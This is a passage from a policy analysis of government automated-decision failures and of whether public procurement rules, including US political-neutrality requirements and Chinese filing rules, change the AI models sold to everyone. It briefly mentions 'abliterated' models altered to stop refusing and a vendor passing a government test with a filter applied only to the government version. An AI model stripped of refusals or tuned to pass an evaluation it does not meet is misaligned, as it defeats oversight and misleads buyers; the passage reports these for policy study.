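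The people wrongly charged could complain, but in the agency's accounts the false debts looked like recovered money, which was the purpose of the scheme. Robodebt's invalid debts averaged about A$4,000 per person. If the same formula had instead overpaid 433,000 people by that much, the government would have been A$1.7 billion short, and the finance department would have asked why. Michigan's agency also needed money, and the Post Office collected cash from postmasters to cover losses that didn't exist. These gains were temporary, and Robodebt lost money overall, but the officials who promised the savings didn't have to pay the bill. The judge who approved the 2026 settlement called them "insulated and detached" from the consequences, according to SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*.

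Agencies could also give way to determined complainants one at a time and keep using the system on people who didn't know how to fight it or couldn't afford to. After Madeleine Masterton sued over a Robodebt in February 2019, the department recalculated the debt within a week, and the government then tried to keep the court from ruling on averaging. It did the same in Amato's case. Tribunals had been canceling individual debts since 2016, but Australia didn't routinely publish these decisions, so other people couldn't easily learn that someone had won. The Post Office's settlement over the 2003 dispute also ended one complaint while the system stayed in use.

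Stopping also meant admitting that earlier decisions were wrong, which became harder every month. In early 2017 Australia could have abandoned averaging after 18 months. By 2019 it faced refunds to hundreds of thousands of people and questions about who had misled the Ombudsman. Ministers had praised the scheme as a way to catch people who cheated the welfare system, and one had used claimants' personal information in the media to deflect criticism.

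Pressure to fix or drop these systems eventually came from institutions outside the agencies, rather than from customers leaving, but those institutions were unreliable too. The Australian Ombudsman's 2017 report helped keep Robodebt going, and Dutch judges upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years. Court challenges succeeded when enough people could bring a case together, as the postmasters did, or when someone had free legal help and refused to settle for a canceled debt. Journalists made the Dutch affair hard to ignore, but their reports about New York's chatbot didn't get it taken down. The city's voters had a chance to replace the mayor 19 months later, but the chatbot was not a major election issue.

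Very little of this pressure reached suppliers. Two of the four older systems had no outside supplier to punish, and Fujitsu kept its customer partly because thousands of branches couldn't open without its software. A company watching these cases would have little reason to expect to lose public contracts over a harmful product.

### What carries over to language models

Robodebt, MiDAS and Horizon mostly followed fixed rules. The Dutch risk model, which learned from past cases, was closer to modern AI. The incentives would be much the same if an agency used a language model to find overpayments, because false accusations would still look like savings and claimants still couldn't choose another benefits office.

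Errors made by a language model would be harder to prove than Robodebt's. Anyone who understood Robodebt's formula could show in a few lines why it was wrong, and a single legal argument applied to everyone with an averaged debt. A language model might misread one person's payslip and overlook another's letter, so a court would have no common formula to strike down. Measuring a low error rate would take thousands of test cases, more than most claimants' lawyers could run. If the agency doesn't keep the model's prompts and answers, it may be impossible to find out why someone was accused.

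The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies explain their automated decisions in plain language, offer a clear way to challenge them, and publish the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It also suggested giving a body the power to audit such systems. Publishing the rules would have exposed Robodebt immediately, but it would reveal much less about a language model, whose instructions may be reasonable even when its answers aren't. An auditor would need the model's test results and records of real cases.

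Agencies can replace language models more easily than older systems, as the Food and Drug Administration did with Claude. The Post Office has struggled for years to replace Horizon. But New York City could have taken its chatbot offline in an afternoon and was still slow to do it, because nobody in charge faced consequences for leaving it up.

Human review protects people only if the reviewer can reject the result and has time to look for mistakes. In Michigan, the findings that no person had checked were wrong most often, which suggests that review helps. But review was not enough elsewhere. Dutch officials took part in the decisions that ruined families, and Robodebt's managers responded to criticism in 2017 by adding a manual step before the same faulty calculation.

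### Are these failures typical?

The four older cases are famous because the systems failed badly and stayed in use for so long. A system that an agency quietly dropped after two months would not lead to a royal commission. We can therefore learn from these cases how a failing system stays in use, but not how often that happens.

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) studied 61 automated systems that governments in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States and Europe had paused or canceled, in areas such as fraud detection, child welfare and policing. Some agencies concluded that a system didn't work well enough, while others stopped after legal action or public criticism. A University of Southampton article about the study, *Governments' use of automated decision-making systems reflects systemic issues of injustice*, gives facial recognition in Canada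 and the United States as an example of use that ended after controversies became public. So agencies sometimes abandon automated systems without a court order. But the study covered only systems that governments had stopped, so it can't show what share of failing systems remain in use.

Governments withdrew some failing systems quickly. In August 2020, after canceling exams because of the pandemic, England used an algorithm to set students' final school grades. It lowered nearly 40% of the grades that teachers had recommended. Students protested, and the government withdrew the results after four days. Hundreds of thousands of families had learned the grades on the same morning, could compare them with the teachers' recommendations, and had university places at stake. The government also gained nothing from lowering grades.

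In 2017, Illinois dropped commercial software meant to predict which children were in danger of serious injury or death, about two years after its child welfare agency signed up for it. The software rated thousands of children at extreme risk but missed some who later died. The agency's director said publicly that it didn't seem to be predicting much. In this case the errors hurt the buyer, because caseworkers were flooded with urgent alerts and the agency's leaders had to answer for the deaths.

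Private companies also leave faulty systems running. In 2018 the bank Wells Fargo disclosed that, because of a software error that lasted about eight years, it had wrongly denied mortgage relief to about 870 customers, 545 of whom lost their homes. Bank customers can usually switch, but a homeowner who has fallen behind on payments can't easily get a mortgage elsewhere. These customers also couldn't see the calculation, and the bank had no complaint that pointed clearly to the software.

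The Dutch compensation payments are hard to explain by money alone. The finance ministry gave €30,000 or more to thousands of people who weren't victims, despite warnings from officials. After the scandal, ministers may have thought it politically safer to pay too many parents than to accuse another innocent one.

These comparisons suggest that public ownership matters less than who an error hurts and how visible it is. The failures of England's grading algorithm and the Illinois software, both public systems, were obvious and hurt the people in charge. Wells Fargo was private, but its victims couldn't leave or see the fault. But governments run more systems that people can't leave, such as those for taxes, benefits and policing, so they have more chances to make this kind of mistake.

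## When has government buying changed what everyone else is sold?

Suppliers seldom faced serious consequences when public systems failed, but governments have sometimes changed a whole market by setting terms for what they buy. The evidence that this happened is good for green buildings and facial recognition, and weaker for energy-saving computers and accessible software. In an older case, the US government told its agencies to buy one kind of computer network, but nearly everyone, including many of those agencies, used another.

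### Green buildings in California

By 2008, 40 California cities had adopted green building policies. Most covered only the city's own buildings, and the usual requirement was LEED certification from the nonprofit US Green Building Council. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) tested whether private developers in these cities also built more LEED buildings, although they weren't required to.

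Cities with such policies were larger, richer and greener than others, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading. Simcoe and Toffel used data on 735 cities to match 26 that had adopted a policy with 180 that hadn't. The matched cities had similar populations and similar shares of Toyota Prius cars, a rough measure of residents' environmental views. They also matched 80 cities that bordered an adopting city with 291 others.

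| Outcome, 2001–2008 | Extra per year of the policy | Relative to the sample average |
|---|---|---|
| Private LEED projects in adopting cities | 2.1 | 30% |
| Private LEED projects in neighboring cities | 0.15 | 12% |
| Newly accredited LEED professionals in adopting cities | 9.2 | 22% |
| Newly accredited LEED professionals in neighboring cities | 0.7 | 10% |

The neighboring cities had no policy, so favorable treatment by their planning officials probably doesn't explain the increase there. The result for adopting cities is less certain. When Simcoe and Toffel followed the same cities over time, private LEED building grew faster in adopting cities after the policy than in the matched cities, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

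They think the policies broke a deadlock. Architects and builders had little reason to learn LEED before they had customers for it, and developers didn't want to commit to it before they could hire people who knew it. A city that had to build to the standard gave architects and builders their first guaranteed LEED work, and private developers could then hire them.

Two other explanations fit the data less well. If the policies had worked by making people aware of LEED, they should have had more effect in greener cities, but they didn't. If they had worked by lowering suppliers' prices, the effect should have been weaker in large cities, where suppliers already competed, but it wasn't.

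AI testing may be stuck in a similar deadlock. Few companies sell independent tests of a model's honesty because few customers ask for them, and customers can't ask for a service that hardly exists. If agencies required such tests, the testers they paid could also work for banks and hospitals.

But Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their results to very different markets. They studied a market in which government accounted for 26% of US spending on maintenance and repair construction, LEED was new, and owners of certified buildings could charge 3 to 5% more rent. They also point out that a sharp cutoff can backfire, because suppliers that would have gone further may do only enough to meet it.

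### Facial recognition in China

Chinese police forces buy facial-recognition software from private companies, and the companies get access to surveillance video to build it. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) examines whether this access also led to more products for private customers.

"Data-intensive Innovation and the State" identifies 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition AI companies and links them to government contracts from 2013 to 2019. It compares companies whose first police contract came from an area with many surveillance cameras per resident with those whose first came from an area with few. Because both groups had a police contract, the comparison largely removes the effect of benefits that any such contract brings, such as money and reputation.

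Over three years, the companies with access to more video released 1.9 more commercial products than the others, a 20.2% increase over their level before the contract. They also released 2.9 more products for government, a 51.9% increase. The two groups had followed similar trends before their contracts. The commercial result also held when contracts from Beijing and Shanghai were excluded, and when contracts from a company's home province were excluded, so political connections are an unlikely explanation.

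The main reason seems to be that a company can use the same data and algorithms for both government and commercial products. For example, it could train software on police video to follow one person from camera to camera, then adapt it to follow shoppers around a store. Yang told Harvard Magazine that companies therefore don't have to choose between assigning their engineers to government work and assigning them to commercial work (*Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage*, 2022).

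The study counts software releases, so it doesn't show whether the products were better or sold well. It also uses a neural network to sort products by intended customer, and the network was right only about 72% of the time in tests. The study's findings were similar under stricter sorting rules.

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that police forces bought more facial recognition after local unrest, and that areas with more facial recognition then had less unrest in weather that usually encourages protest. Companies that won a police contract after unrest produced 48.6% more software within two years, including more for commercial customers, and became three times as likely to start exporting. Companies without contracts didn't seem to suffer.

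A state that bought AI to control protest therefore also helped expand the supply of AI to shops and foreign customers. But these studies measure how much software the companies produced, not how it behaved, so they don't show whether, for instance, the police's preferences about whom to watch carried over into the commercial products.

OMB's purchasing memo restricts how vendors can train language models on US agencies' non-public data. This protects people whose tax and benefits records the agencies hold, but it also mostly prevents vendors from using those records to make their ordinary products more accurate about taxes and benefits.

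### Energy-saving computers

In 1992 the US Environmental Protection Agency introduced the Energy Star label for computers and monitors that used 30 watts or less when idle. Manufacturers could already make such machines but complained that nobody wanted them. At one company, the marketing department had told developers not to bother, according to Energy Star's *Product Retrospective* (2012).

In April 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers with the Energy Star label. Harris, Bartholomew and colleagues write in *Using Government Purchasing Power to Reduce Equipment Standby Power* that manufacturers rushed to join the program "almost overnight". By the end of 1994 all the major manufacturers had joined, and buyers could choose from more than 2,000 qualifying models, including printers.

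President Bush tried the same method in 2001, when he ordered agencies to buy devices that use no more than one watt on standby, or the lowest level available. Harris and colleagues estimate that the change costs manufacturers between nothing and $1 per device and saves about $10 of electricity over the device's life. Dell promised to redesign its mainstream desktop computers to meet the federal requirement and said customers worldwide would benefit.

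Dell's promise is the most direct example here of a company changing its ordinary product to suit a government buyer. The federal government was probably not a dominant customer, since Harris and colleagues assume it bought about 5% of office equipment. But the improvement was cheap, and manufacturers expected other buyers to follow.

It is harder to know how much would have happened anyway. Efficient power supplies were also smaller and worked in more countries, and officials in Europe and Japan were pressing for lower standby power at the same time. Harris and colleagues forecast that Americans would save almost 4,000 gigawatt-hours a year, but they assumed that half the wider market would follow the federal standard within five years. *Evolution of Energy Efficiency Programs Over Time* (Payne, Cheung and Fisher, 2014) explains that nobody could check this properly later because the Energy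 Department stopped collecting data on products without the Energy Star label.

Payne and colleagues credit the progress partly to public data. The Energy Department asked manufacturers for their products' standby power and published the answers, so buyers could compare models. Its list grew from 80 products at the start of 2002 to nearly 1,500 a year later. GSA's online catalog then marked qualifying products with an icon and showed a warning to officials who tried to buy something else.

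### Accessible software

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires US agencies buying technology to consider whether people with disabilities can use it. A blind employee, for example, may need software that works with a program that reads the screen aloud.

Companies show how well their products meet the rules by filling in a standard form called the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template. According to EASI (2003), an industry group led by Microsoft devised the form with the government, and companies post their completed forms on their websites. A university or a bank can read the same form that a federal buyer reads, at no extra cost to the vendor.

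In *It's Time to Update the U.S. Public Accessibility Procurement Standard*, Microsoft's Alex Li described Section 508 as the de facto accessibility standard around the world. Work on updating it also informed Europe's purchasing standard, EN 301 549, according to *Europe's New Accessibility Procurement Standard Can Be a Model for the World* by Li's colleague Laura Ruby. The rules also created business for specialists, much as LEED did for accredited architects. eWeek's *ROI on Accessibility* names several companies that competed to help others comply.

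These accounts come largely from companies with a commercial interest, and they show that the standard and the form spread, not that software became easier to use. In *Governmentwide Findings*, a federal assessment, 73% of the 231 bodies that issue solicitations reported including accessibility requirements at least regularly, but respondents were generally weak at checking that purchases complied. *Acquisition and Procurement*, another federal assessment, warns that an agency that leaves the requirements out has trouble holding the vendor responsible later.

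OMB's neutrality memo could have a similar result. A developer that has written a system card for federal buyers can easily publish it for everyone, but the model itself may not change.

### The network standard that few people used

In the 1980s, computers from different manufacturers needed shared rules to exchange data. The US government favored OSI, a set of standards written by international committees, over TCP/IP, the rules that today's internet uses. In September 1986, officials from 19 government organizations began planning how agencies would buy OSI products, according to History of Computer Communications. The resulting policy, GOSIP, required agencies to buy compliant products from August 1990.

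Many network administrators kept running TCP/IP. The policy covered what they bought but not what they used, according to a history that Bob Purvy quotes on an internet history mailing list (Purvy 2022, *GOSIP & compliance*).

OSI was also a worse product. Some of its standards took years to agree on and others were never fully built, while engineers kept testing and improving TCP/IP, according to the Internet Hall of Fame (2015). The government told its agencies to buy OSI but also paid to develop TCP/IP, since two other federal bodies, the National Science Foundation and the defense research agency DARPA, supported the internet throughout the decade.

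Vendors could offer both OSI and TCP/IP. Dave Crocker, who managed engineers at a networking company, recalls in the same discussion (Crocker 2022) that the company developed some OSI products but also sold TCP/IP. Much of its TCP/IP revenue came from Europe, where support for OSI was strongest. Such a company could satisfy official buyers with its OSI products and leave its TCP/IP products unchanged.

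Agencies could repeat the mistake with AI if they buy a model for its neutrality but employees prefer the chatbots on their phones.

### What a vendor weighs up

A vendor that agrees to a government's requirement can either change its product for everyone or make a separate government version. It will save money by changing the product for everyone if:

(cost per other customer − what each would pay for the change) × number of other customers < cost of a separate version

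If other customers dislike the change, the amount they would pay for it is negative, so the left side grows. The vendor first has to decide whether to comply at all, which makes sense only if the government's business is worth more than the cheaper option costs.

Suppose a computer manufacturer sells 50,000 machines to the government and 950,000 to other customers, who don't care about standby power. (The numbers in these examples are invented.) A better power supply costs $1, so putting it in the other customers' machines costs $950,000. A separate production line for the government would cost $2 million. If the government's orders bring in $2.5 million in profit, the manufacturer improves every machine.

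Suppose an AI developer has 10 million private subscribers, each worth $200 a year. The government wants a change that would make 0.5% of them cancel if they got it too, costing the developer $10 million a year. A system prompt for government accounts would cost $100,000. If a prompt can't produce the change, the developer would have to retrain the model, and maintaining a separate retrained model for the government would cost $30 million a year.

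| Yearly profit from the government | If a system prompt is enough | If the change needs retraining |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | Government version only | Developer turns down the contract |
| $15 million | Government version only | Developer changes the model for everyone |

More government business makes no difference in the middle column, because the developer can always satisfy the government cheaply without changing the product it sells to others. It matters in the last column, where keeping the change out of that product is expensive.

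If other subscribers liked the change, the developer would have good reason to offer it to everyone. It might have done so without the government, except if it hadn't realized that subscribers wanted the change, as with efficient computers, or if it depended on suppliers who were waiting for customers, as with green buildings.

### Which conditions hold for AI models?

**The state's share of sales** is small for the largest developers. It is perhaps 1% for Anthropic, whereas Harris and colleagues assumed that the federal government alone bought 5% of office equipment. The share could be much larger for Mistral or Cohere. It matters less in China, where every public chatbot needs the regulator's approval anyway.

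A second version for government costs little to make if a system prompt or filter is enough. Some developers already run a separate government service, such as Claude for Government, for security reasons, which makes it easier to give the model different instructions for officials.

**Other customers' wishes** differ by feature. Most want accurate answers, but few would pay to protect strangers from harm.

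Compliance is much harder to check for AI models than for computers. Anyone with a meter can measure a computer's standby power, and the result stays true for as long as the machine works, but test results for a model are expensive to get and soon out of date. Even for computers, a 2010 audit of Energy Star raised doubts about figures that manufacturers supplied, and the program came to rely on outside testing.

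The conditions combine differently for each feature a government might ask for:

| Feature | Can the vendor cheaply limit it to government accounts? | Do other customers want it? | Can buyers check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer invented facts | Only partly, since much depends on training | Yes | Yes, with a large test |
| Resistance to malicious instructions hidden in documents | Only partly | Yes, especially businesses that use agents | Large differences, with skilled testers |
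| Refusal of dangerous requests | Partly, through filters | Few would pay for it | Large differences, with skilled testers |
| Political neutrality | Often, through a system prompt | They disagree about what it means | Only against a disputed standard |
| A published system card | No, once it is public | Some do | They can see that it exists, but not easily whether it is true |

Accuracy and resistance to hijacking are the qualities most likely to spread to the models everyone else buys, but private customers already demand both, so it would be hard to show that a government caused any improvement. A government could make more difference to how models refuse dangerous requests, because few customers would pay for that. It would have to test refusals in the model the public uses, since a vendor can pass a test of the government's version by adding a filter only to that version.

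## Do political requirements from governments change the models sold to everyone?

The US and Chinese governments both set political requirements for language models. The US rule on truth and neutrality applies only to models that federal agencies buy, and there is little sign so far that it has changed the models everyone else uses. Chinese models keep their political restrictions when people in other countries use them, probably because of a licensing law that covers the whole Chinese market rather than because of government purchasing.

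### The vendor's choice

A simpler version of the earlier cost comparison, again only an illustration, shows when a political requirement should spread to all customers. Let G be the vendor's yearly revenue from the government, F the yearly cost of a separate government version, and L the yearly commercial loss from applying the requirement to everyone.

| Comparison | What the vendor does |
|---|---|
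| L is below both F and G | Changes the general model |
| F is below both L and G | Builds a government version |
| Neither | Turns the government down |

Suppose a government contract is worth $50 million to a vendor, building a separate government version costs $5 million, and changing the general model would lose the vendor $20 million. The separate version leaves the vendor $45 million and changing the general model leaves it $30 million, so it builds the separate version and other customers see no change. If changing the general model would lose only $2 million, that option leaves $48 million, so the vendor chooses it and the government's rule applies to every customer.

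L is hard to estimate for a political rule because a change that pleases some subscribers may drive others away. L is negative if customers like the change on balance.

System prompts and filters keep F low. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked models to praise and criticize 50 pairs of subjects from opposite political sides, such as Obama and Reagan, and an AI grader compared the answers. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 39.3% for treating both sides in the same tone. Adding the instructions on even-handedness that Anthropic uses on its public website raised that score to 50.8%, but lowered the helpfulness score from 64.3% to 52.4% because Claude hedged more. A developer could add such a prompt only for government accounts, at almost no cost, so that its other customers wouldn't get the extra hedging.

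The US order may lower F further, because vendors can disclose their system prompt as evidence of neutrality. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) describes the prompt as an optional form of transparency under the federal rules.

Changes made in training are harder to confine. They alter the model's weights, and a developer normally runs the same weights for all its customers. To keep a trained change out of the public product, the developer would have to maintain two sets of weights and test both at every release. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for censorship. A filter on a company's own service affects only that service, but a limit in the weights is in every copy of the model.

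The three amounts leave out general political pressure, which can matter more than contracts. A president who dislikes a chatbot's answers is usually complaining about the public version. Suppose the administration's goodwill is worth $30 million to the vendor in the first example, and the vendor can earn it only by changing the public model. Making that change is then worth $60 million (50 + 30 − 20), compared with $45 million for a separate government version. The vendor changes the public model because of the political pressure, not the purchasing rule, which a separate version would have satisfied.

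### What OpenAI and Anthropic published

Eleven weeks after the July 2025 order, OpenAI published a test of political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each ranging from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. Another model graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1 on five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
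- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing without good reason

GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for political bias than older models. The worst scores among the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Angry liberal questions drew more biased answers than angry conservative ones did. OpenAI released GPT-5 two weeks after the order, so most of the drop in bias must have come from work already under way.

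OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show political bias. The rate among political answers could be much higher, because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in 1,000 concerned politics, 0.01% of all answers would equal a tenth of the political ones.

Anthropic followed on November 13 with *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), which tested six models on 1,350 pairs of requests. The two requests in each pair sought the same kind of help but came from opposite political sides. A model scored well if it helped both sides with equal depth and evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

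The ranking is only rough. Anthropic tested Claude with its system prompt, which includes instructions to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also graded the answers, though GPT-5 agreed with its verdicts on even-handedness 92% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted answers that sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

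Neither company mentioned the order. OpenAI said people use ChatGPT to learn and need to trust it, and Anthropic said it wanted people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair. But Fortune (2025) connected Anthropic's announcement to the administration's campaign against "woke AI", and Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) noted that OMB's guidance on the order was due a week later. A company that wanted to impress federal buyers would have had good reason to publish then.

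But Anthropic reports that it has trained models to discuss politics objectively since early 2024, well before the order. It says it has also published bias results for each new model since February 2025, based on pairs of opposing requests. The Energy Department suggests much the same test in its contract clause of May 2026, so vendors may also have influenced the government.

The clearest change for ordinary users was in Claude's system prompt, which Anthropic had recently updated with instructions such as avoiding unsolicited political opinions and using neutral terms. This may be a spillover from government requirements, but it is limited because companies that build on Claude through its programming interface don't have to follow those standards, and Anthropic could remove the instructions in minutes.

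### Other developers and government versions

In other public statements, companies also give the federal rule little credit. Google told the Washington Post that it designs Gemini to give balanced answers that favor no ideology (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). In *Intellectual freedom by design*, OpenAI describes feedback sessions with groups from across the political spectrum and settings that let users adjust ChatGPT's tone. Such settings could also reduce L, because a subscriber who dislikes the default can change part of it.

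Companies would most naturally respond to the order in a government version of their models. Anthropic already runs Claude for Government, and xAI reportedly told the White House that it had a separate government platform. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how the government and public versions of a model answer political questions. If the government versions are more neutral, agencies may be getting what the order requires without affecting the public.

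### Did the public models move?

A few months after the order, Brookings researchers gave seven chatbots two political quizzes and compared the results with a 2024 study. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports no meaningful move to the right among mainstream chatbots except Grok. Gemini refused to answer any of the questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than the version before it. Because refusals don't reveal a model's lean, quizzes like these could miss a change. The researchers also had to test before OMB's guidance came out in December, so their results can't show its effect.

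Phan and colleagues studied a longer period. Their measure gives higher scores to models that treat both sides alike while still being helpful, so it is closer to what the order requires than a left-right quiz. The older models below all came out by early August 2025, too soon for the order to have had much influence on their training.

| Developer | Model from mid-2025 or earlier | Score | Newest model tested | Score |
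|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 64.7% | GPT-5.5 | 57.2% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 44.4% | Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.8% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.7% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.6% |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 50.5% | Grok 4.3 | 48.4% |

Three of the four got worse. Scores also vary widely between releases. OpenAI's fell from 64.7% for GPT-5 to 43.0% for GPT-5.2 before partly recovering, so Anthropic's 7.4-point improvement could be ordinary variation.

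DeepSeek and Mistral have little reason to satisfy US federal buyers, so their results on the same test provide a rough comparison. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 56.0% and Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 57.0%, about the same as GPT-5.5 and Gemini and better than Claude and Grok. If the order had made federal suppliers' public models more balanced, those models would probably have scored higher than DeepSeek's and Mistral's.

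Studies of political lean from 2026 had similar results. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal), and seven scored between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, was slightly conservative on average, but its answers varied too much to rule out chance.

The Washington Post test mentioned earlier came in June 2026, eleven months after the order. Schaul asked six models more than two dozen political questions and limited each answer to 30 words. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43%, Grok 4.3 in 40% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7%. Claude gave both sides in the other 57% of its answers, and Gemini in 93%. Even Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab built to be conservative,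 gave only left-leaning arguments in half of its answers.

OpenAI couldn't reproduce the Post's findings, and Google couldn't reproduce the few one-sided answers from Gemini. Anthropic objected that most people don't use Claude this way and that it normally has more room for context. A 30-word limit does make it hard to describe two sides, but Gemini managed it, so the other developers could have done so if they had made it a priority.

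*Changing Tunes* tracked answers from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models to 200 political questions every week for 36 weeks. The answers stayed mostly neutral but drifted slightly to the right, often when a new version came out, and they became more hedged over time. This is the best evidence that vendors may have responded to Washington. But all three companies sell to the US government, so the study could not compare them with developers that don't. The questions also came from real changes in regulation, and a newer model might answer differently only because its training data covers newer policies.

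### Could something else explain a change?

Users were asking for more balance before the government did. In May, Harrison (2025) described a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning bias in popular models. Andrew Hall, who co-wrote the study, later told the Post that people preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party's views. If that holds for paying customers, L is negative for at least some kinds of neutrality, and we should expect vendors to move toward those kinds without a government order.

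Some companies had stated this aim years earlier. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to make ChatGPT's default version as neutral as possible. Models can also drift for no obvious political reason. ZME Science's *ChatGPT seems to be shifting to the right* describes a study that found a significant rightward move between versions of ChatGPT from June and November 2023, when Joe Biden was president and no federal neutrality rule existed. A similar move in 2025 or 2026 would therefore, by itself, be weak evidence that the order had influenced the models.

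The new administration was also exerting general pressure before the order. Early in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg apologized for "too much censorship" on Meta's social networks, an apology unrelated to selling language models to agencies.

Grok shifted the most, and its owner is the most likely cause. Brookings reports that in July 2025, Grok's answer for the biggest threat to Western civilization was misinformation. Elon Musk called the answer "idiotic" and promised to fix it, and a version released the next day gave low birth rates instead. The New York Times found that the July version's answers to more than half of a set of political questions were further to the right than the May version's. According to The Decoder, Grok's answer on trans rights in the Post's test was right-leaning and matched Musk's own position. Musk had a reason to make these changes even if no agency bought Grok.

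The order may still have affected when companies published their tests and how much they publicized them. That would be a spillover, since anyone can read the results and use Anthropic's test for free, but a much smaller one than a change in the models' politics.

### Chinese models outside China

For a Chinese developer, G is much larger than government revenue, because it can't offer the public a model that fails the filing tests. Nearly every developer will therefore comply. Developers could still make a different version for customers abroad, but the evidence suggests that they often don't.

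*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all six Chinese models tested on Taiwan's sovereignty failed. MiniMax M2 passed 5 of 10 questions in Chinese and 6 of 10 in English. Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 passed none in either language.

A low score like this could come from a model that is cautious about every political dispute. Liu and colleagues tested for this by giving models the same requests and changing only the country. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional place. They also refused requests to organize people more often than requests for criticism, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. This fits research on Chinese social media, where censors have tolerated some criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. Chinese models with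 published weights, which anyone can run outside China, also refused more often when the request concerned China.

*Guided Intelligence*, by Colville, Yang and colleagues, tested models from ten companies, including foreign firms that had built on Chinese models. None was completely free of official Chinese messaging. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which has an interest in foreign influence, paid for the study. The researchers judged the answers themselves and usually asked each question only three times, so the study is better evidence that models can repeat this messaging than of how often they do.

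A government can fund domestic AI and still get another government's political messages. The Japanese company Abeja built a model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and has received 100 million yen (about $647,000) from Japan's economy ministry to develop new models. When the researchers asked the model in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, its answers repeated Beijing's denials, and one included the words "I am inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government". When they asked about the disputed Senkaku Islands, its answer acknowledged Japanese control, but when the question also used the Chinese name, Diaoyu, its answer described the islands as Chinese territory since ancient times.

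Colville and colleagues also mention a chatbot for Ugandan languages built on Qwen, one of more than 2,800 models that developers made from a single version of Qwen2.5 in October and November 2025. They didn't test it, so their work doesn't show whether it repeats Chinese positions. Qwen models' answers vary by language in ways that are hard to predict. For example, Qwen2.5 listed criticisms of China's international reputation in English, Malay and Vietnamese but not in Thai or Hindi. The chatbot's developers may also have trained much of this behavior away. If the chatbot does repeat Chinese positions, a journalist who asks about Chinese lending might notice, but someone who asks about crops or school fees probably wouldn't.

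After DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, some developers tried to remove the controls and released "abliterated" versions, altered so that the model would stop refusing. These versions answered more questions but still gave selective accounts that favored the Chinese government. Slanted answers are harder to spot and train away than refusals because they can look like normal answers. Thorough retraining might remove the slant, but a small company would rather spend the money on features its customers can see.

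*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes an internal feature in DeepSeek-R1, and a similar one in Qwen3, linked to agreement with the Chinese government. The researchers wrote 30 neutral questions to measure how these features affect the models' answers. If developers could reliably turn such a feature down, they might be able to change a model's political answers more precisely and with much less retraining.

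Some of the political control is applied outside the model's weights. On Moonshot's international website, Kimi K2 Thinking could search the web and gave more balanced answers about Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom than the downloadable version did. But on some questions, the website began an answer based on international sources and then replaced it with a refusal, which suggests a separate filter. A company that downloads the model avoids this filter but gets the version that gives more slanted answers.

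Government purchasing probably didn't cause these differences, since the two Shanghai tenders offered almost no points for how a model behaved. The filing tests are a more likely cause, because every public chatbot has to pass them. But regulation may not explain all of the differences. Liu and colleagues point out that Chinese and American models also differ in their training data and design, so comparing them can't prove that regulation is the cause. For instance, Chinese state media appear in training data and can make a model more favorable to the government without any instruction from a regulator.

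### Does political training change anything else?

Phan and colleagues tested this on a small model, Qwen3-14B. They trained it on about 500 requests to praise or criticize something political, rewarding helpful answers, and about 500 neutral questions, rewarding answers midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example. For the neutral questions they multiplied a score for balance by a score for substance:

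| Answer | Balance | Substance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and informative | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Balanced but evasive | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Informative but strongly slanted | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Useless | Any | 0 | 0 |

A model therefore couldn't get a high reward by avoiding politics. The combined score on the test described earlier rose from 36.3% to 78.3%, higher than any leading model's.

The training also reduced refusals on a separate set of political tasks from 4% to none. The model's forced choices between policies, which had put it close to leading Democrats, moved toward the center. It came much closer to valuing the lives of people of different races equally, although the training didn't target this. These side effects look mostly good, but they show that a vendor can't assume political training will change only political answers.

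The experiment also suggests that such training may be cheap, since 1,000 prompts were enough. A large developer would still have to test and maintain the second model, which probably adds more to F than the training does.

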